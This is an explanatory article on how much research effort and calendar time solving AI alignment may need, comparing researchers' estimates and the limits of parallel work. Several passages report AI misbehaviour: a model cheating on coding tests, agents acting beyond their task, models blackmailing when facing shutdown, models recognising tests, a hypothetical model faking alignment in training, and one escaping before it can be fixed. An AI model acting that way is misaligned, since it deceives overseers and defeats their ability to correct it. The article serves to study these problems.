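# Estimates of the research effort and time needed to solve AI alignment

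## What is being estimated when people ask how much work alignment needs

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even where they cannot check what it does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at full speed for much longer. Estimates of the remaining work range from a few years of engineering to generations of theory. Researchers compare these estimates with AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability, to judge whether there is enough time.

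The figures are hard to compare. One person may be counting labour and another calendar years, and two people who both count years may have different end points in mind.

### A failure, and the problem of checking

When a programmer asks an AI model for software and supplies tests for it, the model can write software that does the job, or it can write code that only passes those tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, often did the latter, according to *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to pass tests, which is usually close to what the developer wanted but sometimes very far from it.

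A programmer who reads the code can catch and correct this cheat, but nobody can yet predict from a training method how a model will behave in situations unlike those in its training. Pachocki regards this as the fundamental challenge of alignment and cites a recent incident involving the company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside the scope of their task, against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of when such training carries over to new situations, and Pachocki doubts that people can produce one soon without help from more powerful AI.

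Much of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The word "virtually" allows for tasks that leave no room for improvement, such as noughts and crosses, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith exempts in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). In 2023 developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of a research team under Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said this method will not extend to superintelligence because people cannot reliably judge the work of systems much smarter than they are.

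Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for humans to check directly, generally with other AI systems as assistants. Jan Leike described a simple version in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). One model writes a program and a second model critiques it. A person who would never have found a bug unaided can often confirm it once the critique points to the line containing it. Researchers can measure the benefit by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and seeing how often people find it with and without the assistant.

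Filan worried that people might accidentally train a critic to produce criticisms that merely sound right to people, and then use that critic to train the next one. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out, and proposed to test it by deliberately training deceptive models and checking whether the oversight caught them. Such tests only simulate the situation scalable oversight is meant for. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic observed in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the field had hardly met that situation, because people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reading the record of it.

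### Effort, calendar time and scale

A researcher-year, or person-year, is the work one researcher does full time in one year. It measures total effort, not how long the work takes. Ten researchers working for ten years supply 100 researcher-years, and so do 100 researchers working for one year.

Whether the two projects achieve the same thing depends on the problem. Suppose it has five steps, each of which takes at least a year and needs the result of the step before. The ten researchers may well finish, but the hundred will complete only the first step in their single year, despite spending as much effort. Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another, however many people are available. Parallel work is work that many researchers can divide up and do at the same time.

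The relation is easy to write down. If a problem needs *W* researcher-years in all and contains *S* years of serial time, then *N* researchers need at least

*T* = max(*W*/*N*, *S*) years.

With *W* = 100 and *S* = 5, ten researchers need ten years, twenty need five, and two hundred still need five. These times are lower bounds because they assume that people can divide the parallel part perfectly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has given a numerical model of the same trade-off. One example of a serial step in AI research is the initial training of a large model, which Leike put at a few months. An experiment that needs the finished model has to wait for that training, however large the team is.

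Scale, meaning how many people or how much money or computing power a project has, is a separate matter. OpenAI's announcement set a target of four years, which is a duration, and promised 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, which is a measure of scale. Neither figure shows how much research OpenAI thought the problem would take.

Computing power matters here because it may substitute for human research labour. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. Leike imagined such systems doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. At 1,000 researcher-years a week, a task of 100,000 researcher-years would take 100 weeks, or about two years, if all of it could be done in parallel. If the same task included ten years of serial work that faster thinking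 could not shorten, it would take at least ten years. How daunting an estimate in researcher-years sounds therefore depends greatly on whether people or AI systems will do the research.

The units also affect how a field can respond to a shortfall. It can hire people or buy computers if it lacks effort, but if it lacks serial time, it has to start its longest steps earlier or find a way to shorten them. If it can do neither, it needs AI development to slow down.

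### Three finishing lines

The nearest end point is to align the next model, one generation more capable than existing models. Leike said in 2023 that this was much easier than aligning superintelligence, a problem he had no answer to and thought might be beyond any living human. His later experience supports the claim that aligning the next model is much easier. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI agent try to lure them into misbehaviour while another AI scores the result. *Alignment is not solved* reports that, by this measure, the company's September and November 2025 models were clearly better than those from May. In one family of tests, which included blackmail by models facing shutdown, a fairly simple set of training data and prompts reduced misbehaviour to about zero.

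If this is the standard, the remaining work looks like months of engineering. But developers have to meet it again with every model, so the effort needed to align one model is a poor guide to the total. Leike calls the present stage easy mode, because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) adds that models have become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A model that does more of the world's work needs a lower failure rate, so developers can end up further from the standard they need even if alignment steadily improves.

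A more distant goal is an AI good enough to take over the research. In Leike's version, people need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. The argument for stopping there is that if human researchers could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, an equally able AI could do so too, and faster. It would begin by aligning a somewhat better successor, which would continue the work, so human researchers would have to align only the first model.

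In 2023, Filan objected to Leike that a system that can do this research must be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong, which sounded like the kind of system people were afraid of. Filan asked what would be left for such a system to solve if researchers could already align it. Leike replied that much of the work would consist of small, well-defined tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, which do not require an AI with long-term goals of its own. He also said that the order in which useful and dangerous skills appear is an empirical question. An estimate with this end point therefore depends on a question that nobody had answered at the time.

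Hubinger supports the plan but still thinks people must work on the hard parts themselves. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those parts first. Research may still need a great deal of human labour when the hard problems arrive, and a developer in a race may not have time to leave everything to the end. He and Leike agree that current models are the easy case and that the hard case remains unsolved, but they differ in emphasis over how much of it people should tackle before the handover. Someone who expects a clean handover can leave most of the work out of an estimate of human effort, but that work still takes calendar time.

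The last target is superintelligence, where "solve" also needs a definition. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main abilities, and have avoided a loss of control in which AI systems seek power without anyone intending it and end up dominant. He sets aside several stricter standards because people who had met his would have superintelligent help with the rest. One would require people to be able to build still more powerful systems safely, up to the limit of what is possible. Another would require safety methods that need so few extra resources that a careful developer could keep pace with a reckless one. A third would require permanent security. Each would add work, possibly a great deal.

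Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is the best-known of the most pessimistic forecasters, does not require a perfect solution. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that he would accept an AI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. He thought the field was not on course to achieve even that.

### Knowing when the work is done

Alignment has no test of success as definite as a mathematical proof, which others can check. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its 2023 announcement, where it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the solution worked.

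Experts may never all be convinced at the same time that a system is safe. Leike told Filan that he worried less about obviously unsafe systems, which nobody would release, than about a system that was probably fine. In this hypothetical, a few experts remain uneasy and ask for a week's delay, which would cost the company a billion dollars in revenue. Their tests are inconclusive, so they ask for another week. Eventually the company loses patience, without anyone having learned that the work is complete.

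Better measurement would help, as Leike hoped, but it has become harder in some respects. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence, although *Alignment is not solved* judges that this effect was small in Anthropic's models up to late 2025. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main method of checking, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, is becoming less dependable as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. An estimate of the time until somebody has a method that works will therefore be shorter, perhaps by years, than an estimate of the time until doubters have good reason to accept it.

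### Many attempts or one

Engineers usually get things wrong at first and then fix them. Suppose, for illustration, that each design for an aligned system has an independent 30% chance of working. Ten attempts then give a 97% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even if nobody learns anything from the failures. To get the same chance from a single attempt, developers must raise the first design's chance of working from 30% to 97% before they switch it on, and the estimate must include all of that work.

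*AGI Ruin* gives two figures, both for conditions easier than those Yudkowsky thinks people face. He allowed that human science could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also guessed that people who somehow obtained a textbook from a century ahead, with the methods that turn out to work, could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, people must succeed within a time limit and on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thinks either the deadline or the lack of retries would be a grave challenge by itself.

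People can still learn something beforehand. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that researchers can study failures that fall short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI trying to seize power. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by practising in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to learn from.

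Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that the whole difficulty is making tests similar enough to real use. When NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992, it knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but it lost contact with the craft three days before arrival, probably because fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve and built up in the lines during eleven months of weightlessness. No ground test would have reproduced those months. He expects a much larger gap between test and use with AI, since any system that is safe to experiment on must be unlike one that could overpower its makers.

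The analogy shows that careful people can fail in this way, but not how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI systems will carry over to stronger ones, which anyone estimating the work would need to know. Hubinger proposes studying this through practice cases, in which researchers deliberately train a model to be misaligned in a known way so that they can tell whether a remedy has worked. They would then use what they learn to design a training process they can trust without being able to check its result. An estimate has to include this preparation if it assumes that alignment must succeed on the first attempt, but can leave much of it to trial and error if it allows retries.

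People may also have some choice about which kind of estimate applies. Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first moment when an AI could disempower humanity if it tried, which people might not recognise when it came. He thinks they could perhaps prevent any single system from ever reaching that position by keeping power spread out and defences strong. Preventing a group of AI systems from reaching it together would be harder, because people would probably rely on some of those systems to restrain the others.

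## What figures have researchers given?

Few researchers have said how many years alignment will take. Many instead compare it with problems people have already tackled, often using a graph that Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted in 2023. Its horizontal axis has five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and in 2023 it was still unsettled after half a century of work by mathematicians. The graph's curves show how likely different groups think each level is. Anthropic's curve is highest between the steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible.

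### What Olah's axis measures

The labels leave it unclear whether a harder problem needs more work or a different kind of work. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) defines difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to align an AI well enough to deal with the risks from unaligned ones. It describes each level by the techniques that would be enough, where Olah used historical projects. Training on human feedback is enough at level 2. At level 6, overseers must also inspect the model's internal workings. By level 8, experiments are useless or too dangerous, so researchers need to understand in advance how a model will generalise. At level 10, alignment is impossible. The levels are only a ranking, and the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 may be much larger than the others, so they can't be converted into a number of years.

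The alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tried to convert Olah's labels into researcher-years, using rough estimates he asked AI models to produce. By these estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years over two centuries, most of it the work of boiler inspectors, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took 3.3 to 3.7 million. Mathematicians had spent 3,000 to 6,000 researcher-years on P versus NP, and Dearnaley guessed, "very arbitrarily", that solving it would take 6,000 to 60,000 in total.

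These figures are loose. The entry for boiler inspectors, for example, is 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years, but the 500 to 1,500 inspectors and 45 years listed beside it multiply to between 22,500 and 67,500. But errors of that size would not change the main result. P versus NP seems to need about as much labour as steam engine safety and roughly a hundredth as much as Apollo, yet Olah placed it beyond both. Dearnaley concludes that past Apollo the axis measures how far a solution depends on new ideas, which a government cannot get just by spending and hiring more.

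### If alignment is only as hard as the steam engine

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says alignment would be relatively easy if developers only needed to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, such as cheating on tests. In that case, he expects them to succeed, though he thinks they could still fail, which would be embarrassing.

Michael Dickens (2026) disagrees in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. Thomas Savery patented a steam-powered pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam vehicle in 1769, after four years' work. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and reportedly drove into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine having to build that vehicle in 1765, with no knowledge of brakes or steering, when any mistake would be fatal.

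In the AI version of this story, a developer aligns a model that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, then scales it up. The methods that worked on the smaller model fail on the larger one. Small changes to the methods would fix the problem, but the larger model is clever enough to pass the tests that caught the smaller one, and it escapes before anyone can make the changes.

One commenter on Dickens's essay said that Olah's axis measures total effort, however people spend it, and could be crudely relabeled in person-hours. On that reading, the extra preparation for a single attempt counts as effort and moves the problem further along the axis. Another commenter took the steam-engine level to mean that current training and testing methods, or others about as easy to develop, keep working up to superintelligence. On either reading, the problem Dickens describes is harder than the steam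 engine.

The reply is fair as a point about definitions, but it makes the steam-engine level much harder to reach. Dearnaley estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 researcher-years, and engineers could learn from two centuries of boiler explosions. If alignment has to work without equivalent failures, the same amount of labour may not be enough.

Dickens also says that a developer might know how to align superintelligence but skip the work because a rival is close behind, which the reply does not address. Olah's axis shows how much work alignment needs, but not whether a company in a race will do it. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction.

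### Between the steam engine and Apollo

Dearnaley thinks solving alignment will probably take more work than making steam engines safe and less than the Apollo program. He counts alignment as solved if people know how to control superintelligence fairly safely before anyone builds it. He estimates that people have already put 3,600 to 27,000 researcher-years into AI safety and alignment, with 10,000 as a middle value. He then asks how far the other fields had got after the same amount of work.

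At the low figure, steam engine safety had reached about 1870. Engineers had safety valves, much of thermodynamics and the outline of a solution, but most of the detailed work remained. At the high figure, they had nearly finished. Dearnaley considers alignment less advanced than that. Rocketry had reached a stage between 1945, when German V-2s could fly 200 miles, and 1954, when an American test missile had flown about the same distance, four years before NASA was founded. He considers alignment further along than that, partly because stock market investors are betting that companies can build and control AI as capable as people. This is weak evidence, since investors can be confident about a technology without knowing whether anyone can make it safe.

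He guesses that the work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the routine part that AI might soon handle. He does not calculate a total, but if his middle estimate of 10,000 researcher-years so far is 10% of the work, the total is about 100,000. His full range for past effort gives totals of 36,000 to 270,000. These totals depend on the 10% figure, which he calls a gut feeling. If the true share were 2%, the middle estimate would be 500,000.

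Hubinger gives no figure in researcher-years. In November 2025 he wrote that alignment could very possibly be as hard as the Apollo programme and that there was little evidence to rule this out. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could come close. He thought the field had not yet encountered most of the reasons to expect alignment to be difficult.

At the beginning of 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a dangerously misaligned model, each with a probability of catastrophe:

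- Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, might create a misaligned agent without any further training. Hubinger gave this a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic and has since cut it to 1–5%, because much larger models have remained predictors.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might bring out a misaligned persona, one of the many characters a model can imitate. He gave this 10–15%.
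- Longer reinforcement learning on tasks such as running a business might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, because gaining money and influence helps with those tasks. He gave this 20–25%.

Developers have already encountered misaligned personas, but Hubinger thinks these were easy to detect because they stated their bad intentions in text that people could read. He expects later ones to hide their intentions better. Weak models imitate a superintelligence poorly, so training favours characters based on fictional AIs, and Hubinger thinks the models that resorted to blackmail in tests were drawing on something like these. As models improve, training may start to favour characters based on their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned character of that kind could be much harder to detect.

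Hubinger still worries most about an agent that runs a business. Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, to keep developers from changing its goals before release. Once it behaved well for that reason, rewarding good results would no longer correct its goals. Hubinger judged that by late 2025 developers had done too little of this kind of training to show whether this happens.

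The evidence therefore mainly concerned the danger he had thought least likely and a mild form of another. That is a good reason not to rule out the Apollo level, but it does not show that alignment is that hard. His case would be much weaker if developers did extensive long-horizon training and found no such agents, even when they looked inside the models.

### Wentworth's eight years

Dearnaley says the comparison with P versus NP is plausible if one believes that most current alignment work will not help with superintelligence and that success needs some abstract advance that very few people are working on. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, holds similar views, yet he has given one of the shortest estimates of how many years solving alignment will take.

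In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth argued that researchers were too confused about what agents are, and what it means for them to have goals, to tell whether a change to an AI brought it closer to being aligned. Similarly, engineers could keep extending the range of gliders without ever reaching the Moon. He wanted to resolve this confusion first and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them, which is a demanding goal. He later became more open to easier targets, such as an AI that lets people correct it.

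Much of his research concerns natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world works. *The Plan* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that any small uncertainty about their motion soon grows, and almost everything an observer knew about them stops being useful for prediction. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help to predict what the gas will do, even for a superintelligence. If human values also depend on such concepts, researchers might find the same concepts inside an AI and direct it towards them.

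The "10-15 years" in Wentworth's 2021 post was his median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for solving alignment. AGI means AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. He gave his plan a better than even chance of working before AGI killed everyone. He also expected the field to have a workable paradigm, with agreed questions and tools, in about five years.

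His estimate for the whole plan appeared a year later, in *The Plan* (2022). He had privately expected it to take about eight years from 2021, with three for the core theory and five for getting the theory to work in practice. In 2022 he thought seven years remained. The same post confuses this estimate with his AGI forecast when it describes the original plan as optimistic about solving alignment within 10 to 15 years. The eight years would end in late 2029, two years before the earliest date in his AGI forecast.

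*The Plan* (2023) says Wentworth had previously given roughly a 10% chance that the ordinary approach of rewarding good behaviour and fixing problems as they appear would be enough. His main objection is that human judges make predictable mistakes, so an AI that learns perfectly what they reward will learn their mistakes too.

By the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he had largely given up hope that the wider field would soon settle on a paradigm. He had expected that to speed up progress a great deal. He and a colleague now expected to do more of the work themselves, and thought they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track. They had also spent three or four months trying to rush the theory into practice by building an image editor, and had learned little from it. He still thought the increase in productivity was possible,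 because working with this colleague had already made him about three times as productive.

The 2025 update has no new odds or number of years. Wentworth describes the main task as finding "the next foothold" in the theory and does not know what it will look like. By then, four of his eight years had passed, and he was still looking for a central part of the theory, for which he had allowed three years. The theory is behind schedule, but this does not prove his eight-year total wrong, because he had always expected theory and practice to overlap.

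### A hundred years, or three hundred

Yudkowsky and Soares give the longest figures. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they repeat Yudkowsky's claim from *AGI Ruin* that a hundred years and unlimited retries would probably be enough. They add that even three hundred years of theoretical work would very likely produce the wrong answer if nobody could make an AI radically smarter a few times and see what happened.

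Yudkowsky and Soares offer no calculation for either number and cite an episode from the history of astronomy as evidence. By 500 CE, they write, scholars agreed that the Sun went around the Earth. Most rejected Copernicus's proposal of the opposite, and opinion turned only after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through a telescope. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI researchers to settle on a wrong theory in the same way, except that the evidence against it would be a superintelligence that kills everyone.

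The example does support part of their claim. Astronomers kept recording the planets' positions for a thousand years without discovering their mistake, and more records of the same kind would not have helped much, because people could fit either arrangement to the data about equally well. Alignment researchers would face the same problem if a right theory and a wrong one predicted the same behaviour from every AI weak enough to study safely.

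Astronomers needed a better instrument, not a disaster, to change their minds. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might provide such an instrument for AI. Hubinger hopes so, because greater capability can help a model behave well in tests without clearly helping it keep its intentions from showing in its internal workings. It is still unclear whether researchers can build such an instrument, but Galileo's example gives them some reason to try.

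A single episode also cannot show how often theory fails when people can't fully test it, and Carlsmith's example of the Moon landing is a case where it succeeded. The argument makes it plausible that centuries of theory could end in a mistake, but it doesn't show that this is very likely, and it gives no reason to choose three hundred years over fifty or a thousand.

### Estimates as a ratio

Some estimates compare a careful route to AGI with the route the world is on:

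*R* = years to build AGI safely / years to build AGI as things stand.

In one version of the ratio, the numerator is the time humanity would need if nobody built AGI until they were more than 95% confident that it was safe. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, a ratio of 1.5 means waiting fifteen years.

One informal attempt to sort the field by this ratio put machine-learning researchers who dismiss alignment as a concern at about 1, and laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind at 1.1 to 1.5. It said that many researchers at places like MIRI took seriously a ratio of 2 or more, possibly much more. These numbers are an outsider's reading of what each group seemed to believe.

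A ratio also depends on how far away AGI is. If safe AGI takes fifteen years regardless, the ratio is 1.5 when AGI is otherwise ten years away and 5 when it is three years away. Ratios that people gave when they expected AGI to take decades therefore do not apply once they expect it soon.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One cuts every possible corner. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least

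min(1.5*T*, *T* + 2) years.

Yudkowsky estimates that working carefully would stretch a two-year project to at least three years and a ten-year project to at least twelve, the latter a ratio of only 1.2. His reasons come from ordinary engineering. A careful team has to build extra parts for monitoring, test more, and turn down quick solutions that nobody can inspect. He notes that NASA has written almost bug-free software at about a hundred times the usual cost per line. He meant his estimate as a minimum that sceptics ought to accept, so it is compatible with believing that the true ratio is far higher.

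### The estimates side by side

Wentworth, Dearnaley and Hubinger gave forecasts that relied heavily on personal judgement. Yudkowsky's 2017 figure is also a forecast, though only of a minimum. The figures of 100 and 300 years illustrate how much retries matter, and the 1,000 person-years in Soares's numerical model is also an illustration. OpenAI's four years was a goal. The table runs roughly from the shortest or easiest to the longest or hardest, with the ratios at the end.

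| Source | Figure | Finishing line | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 4 years | Aligning superintelligence | Goal |
| Wentworth, 2022 | 8 years from 2021 | An AI that pursues human values or a similar target | Forecast |
| Dearnaley, 2026 | About 10% done, implying some 100,000 researcher-years | Knowing how to control superintelligence fairly safely | Forecast |
| Hubinger, 2025 | Possibly as hard as Apollo | Aligning systems that people cannot check | Forecast |
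| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | 100 years probably enough with unlimited retries; 300 years of theory probably not enough without them | Aligning superintelligence | Illustration |
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | At least 50% or 2 years longer, whichever is less | Advanced AI with a better than 25% chance of success | Forecast of a minimum |
| Informal sorting of the field | Ratios of about 1, 1.1–1.5, and 2 or more | More than 95% confidence that AGI is safe | Outsider's reading of other people's forecasts |

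## Can more researchers replace more years?

Dearnaley's figures imply a total of about 100,000 researcher-years, which would take 10,000 people ten years if the work could be divided perfectly among them. Nate Soares thinks it could not, and that calendar time is the resource alignment researchers are most likely to run out of. He supported this view by arguing in 2022 that some of the work cannot be divided, and in 2023 that the best researchers do little to speed each other up.

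### Soares's model

Soares supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He considers 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces. Different people can work on the four at the same time, but adding people to a piece doesn't shorten it.

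Forty people are enough to finish everything in 25 years. Four of them each take a serial piece, and the other 36 each complete five of the short pieces. Four thousand people would also take 25 years.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the project can succeed with a year to spare. A proposed line of research would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, which is 90% of the total effort, but bring AGI two years closer. Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence", because it leaves only 24 years for four pieces that each take 25, and hiring more researchers can't make up the missing year.

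Soares's numbers are illustrative, and he expected AGI in well under 26 years. The result is so stark because he set the deadline just after the longest piece ends. If the serial pieces took 15 years, the same trade would do no harm, and if they took 40, the project would fail with or without it.

When nobody knows how long the serial work will take, losing two years lowers the chance of success by the probability that the work would have finished in those two years. If the longest piece were equally likely to take any time from 5 to 45 years, moving the deadline from 26 years to 24 would lower that chance by 5 percentage points. That is a large loss, but a project badly short of parallel work might reasonably accept it to get more of that work done.

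Soares used the model to criticize people who make AI more capable and say their work helps alignment even more. He thinks a large share of those at the leading laboratories who say this do more harm than good. One reader pointed out that the same reasoning applies to AGI itself. If a long chain of successive discoveries determines when AGI arrives, a researcher who speeds up only the parallel part of building it does not bring it closer. Soares's conclusion therefore requires that little serial work remains before AGI, which would be true if companies can get there mainly by enlarging and refining their current systems.

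### Which work is serial?

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying an artificial mind that already exists. With good tools for looking inside it, many researchers could each examine a different part. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. As a rule of thumb, he expects work to divide well among researchers when it consists of observing how current systems behave, and badly when it depends on a theoretical framework.

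According to Soares, new concepts take time partly because someone has to think about them for years without interruption. He cites Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples. He also thinks a field may have to wait for new people, because researchers often build a theory on slightly wrong concepts, and those who grew up with these concepts struggle to replace them. The next generation learns the flawed theory well enough to understand the problem, and is young enough to find another way of seeing it. He interprets the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics this way.

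If alignment needs three such rounds, a late surge of effort will not be enough. Some people expect the field to catch up near the end, when there is a misaligned AI to study and the best scientists want to work on it. Soares expects at most a few years to remain by then, and he thought even the 25 years in his model was fast for this kind of progress.

His examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be among the hardest kinds of work to divide among people. Engineering is much easier to divide, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody can say what a solution would involve even in principle. Once somebody can, many engineers could help. Leike and Hubinger's experience supports both sides, because ordinary engineering has worked well so far, but only on misbehaviour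 that developers can detect.

It may also be hard to tell in advance which work is serial. Many people seem able to work on interpretability at once, but someone first had to find out how to interpret transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. And parallel experiments may show which theoretical questions matter. A funder who tries to start the longest chains of work first could easily choose the wrong ones. This makes Soares's advice harder to follow, though serial time is still just as scarce.

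The most direct challenge to Soares is that experiments on stronger models may replace theory. On this view, people reason badly from first principles, and AI developers have made rapid progress without concepts that took decades to form. Alignment might need only practical methods that are good enough for today's models. Those models could then help researchers improve the methods for the next models, as long as alignment stayed ahead of capability.

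Soares's later post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gives a partial answer by arguing that a science of how AI systems work would probably make them more powerful far sooner than it made alignment possible. Experiments would then bring powerful AI closer, which would cancel out the time they saved. This is a good reason to doubt that experiments have no drawbacks, but it doesn't show that theory is necessary. If researchers learn enough from each model to make the next one safe, reaching the next one sooner need not be dangerous.

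Some researchers grant that Soares may be right but think they should work as if experiments will be enough. They reason that if alignment needs decades of theory and AGI is a few years away, nothing they do will help. That may be a sensible way to choose a project, but it isn't evidence about how hard alignment is, and it leaves out the possibility of delaying AGI.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same limit in the 1960s, when some hoped to gain speed by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers carried out managed data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven, and that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential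 processing sped up by nearly as much.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law takes only a few steps. Let a job take one unit of time. Suppose a fraction *p* of it can go *s* times faster, while the rest, 1 − *p*, cannot speed up at all. The job now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

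As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*).

A research programme might take a small team 20 years, with five years of theory that must come first and 15 years of experiments that more staff could share, so *p* = 0.75. If new staff make the experiments ten times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1, and the programme takes six and a half years. With unlimited staff, it would still take the five years needed for the theory.

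Once the experiments are down to a year and a half, the theory is worth more attention. Doubling the speed of the theory would save two and a half years, while unlimited extra staff for the experiments would save only one and a half. Similarly, Hill and Marty (2007) find in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that tripling a computer chip's sequential speed can be worthwhile even if it takes nine times the resources, because the rest of the chip sits idle during the sequential part. The equivalent for alignment would be to spend heavily on a few theorists, for instance by hiring experts to teach them the mathematics they need and other people to take over the rest of their work.

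The minimum time in Soares's model is 25 years, because the four serial pieces can be done at the same time as each other and the parallel work. Applying the law carelessly gives the wrong answer of 100 years, because a tenth of the person-years are serial, which suggests at most a tenfold speedup over the 1,000 years one researcher would need. The longest serial chain sets the limit, so knowing only that 10% of alignment work is serial is not enough to tell how long it would take.

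Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that Amdahl's reasoning assumes a problem of fixed size, whereas people who get a bigger computer usually run a bigger problem. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories had three programs that were between 0.4% and 0.8% serial. Amdahl's formula allows these programs speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on the team's 1,024-processor machine. The team enlarged the problems to suit the machine and achieved speedups of more than 1,000 over the time a single processor would need for the enlarged problems.

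More alignment researchers could test more models and look for more kinds of failure in the same number of years. This helps a great deal if each additional test makes AI somewhat safer. But if safety requires one particular theory, doing more of everything else does not bring that theory closer. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that automated researchers would also be limited in how much they could do in parallel, because some experimental steps have to follow others and the researchers must coordinate their work.

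### Adding people to a late project

Amdahl's law overestimates how much adding people speeds up a project, because it leaves out the extra work of dividing the parallel part among them. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks argued that software projects go wrong when managers treat people and months as interchangeable. They are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as when they pick cotton. Otherwise somebody has to train each newcomer, and if every person's part must fit with every other's, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. That is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

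In one of Brooks's examples, a manager gives three people four months for a job of twelve person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which leaves two people making progress. The five people then have one month to do seven person-months of work, and they also lose time to dividing the job again and to extra testing. Brooks reckons that the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. He summed this up, "oversimplifying outrageously", as Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later.

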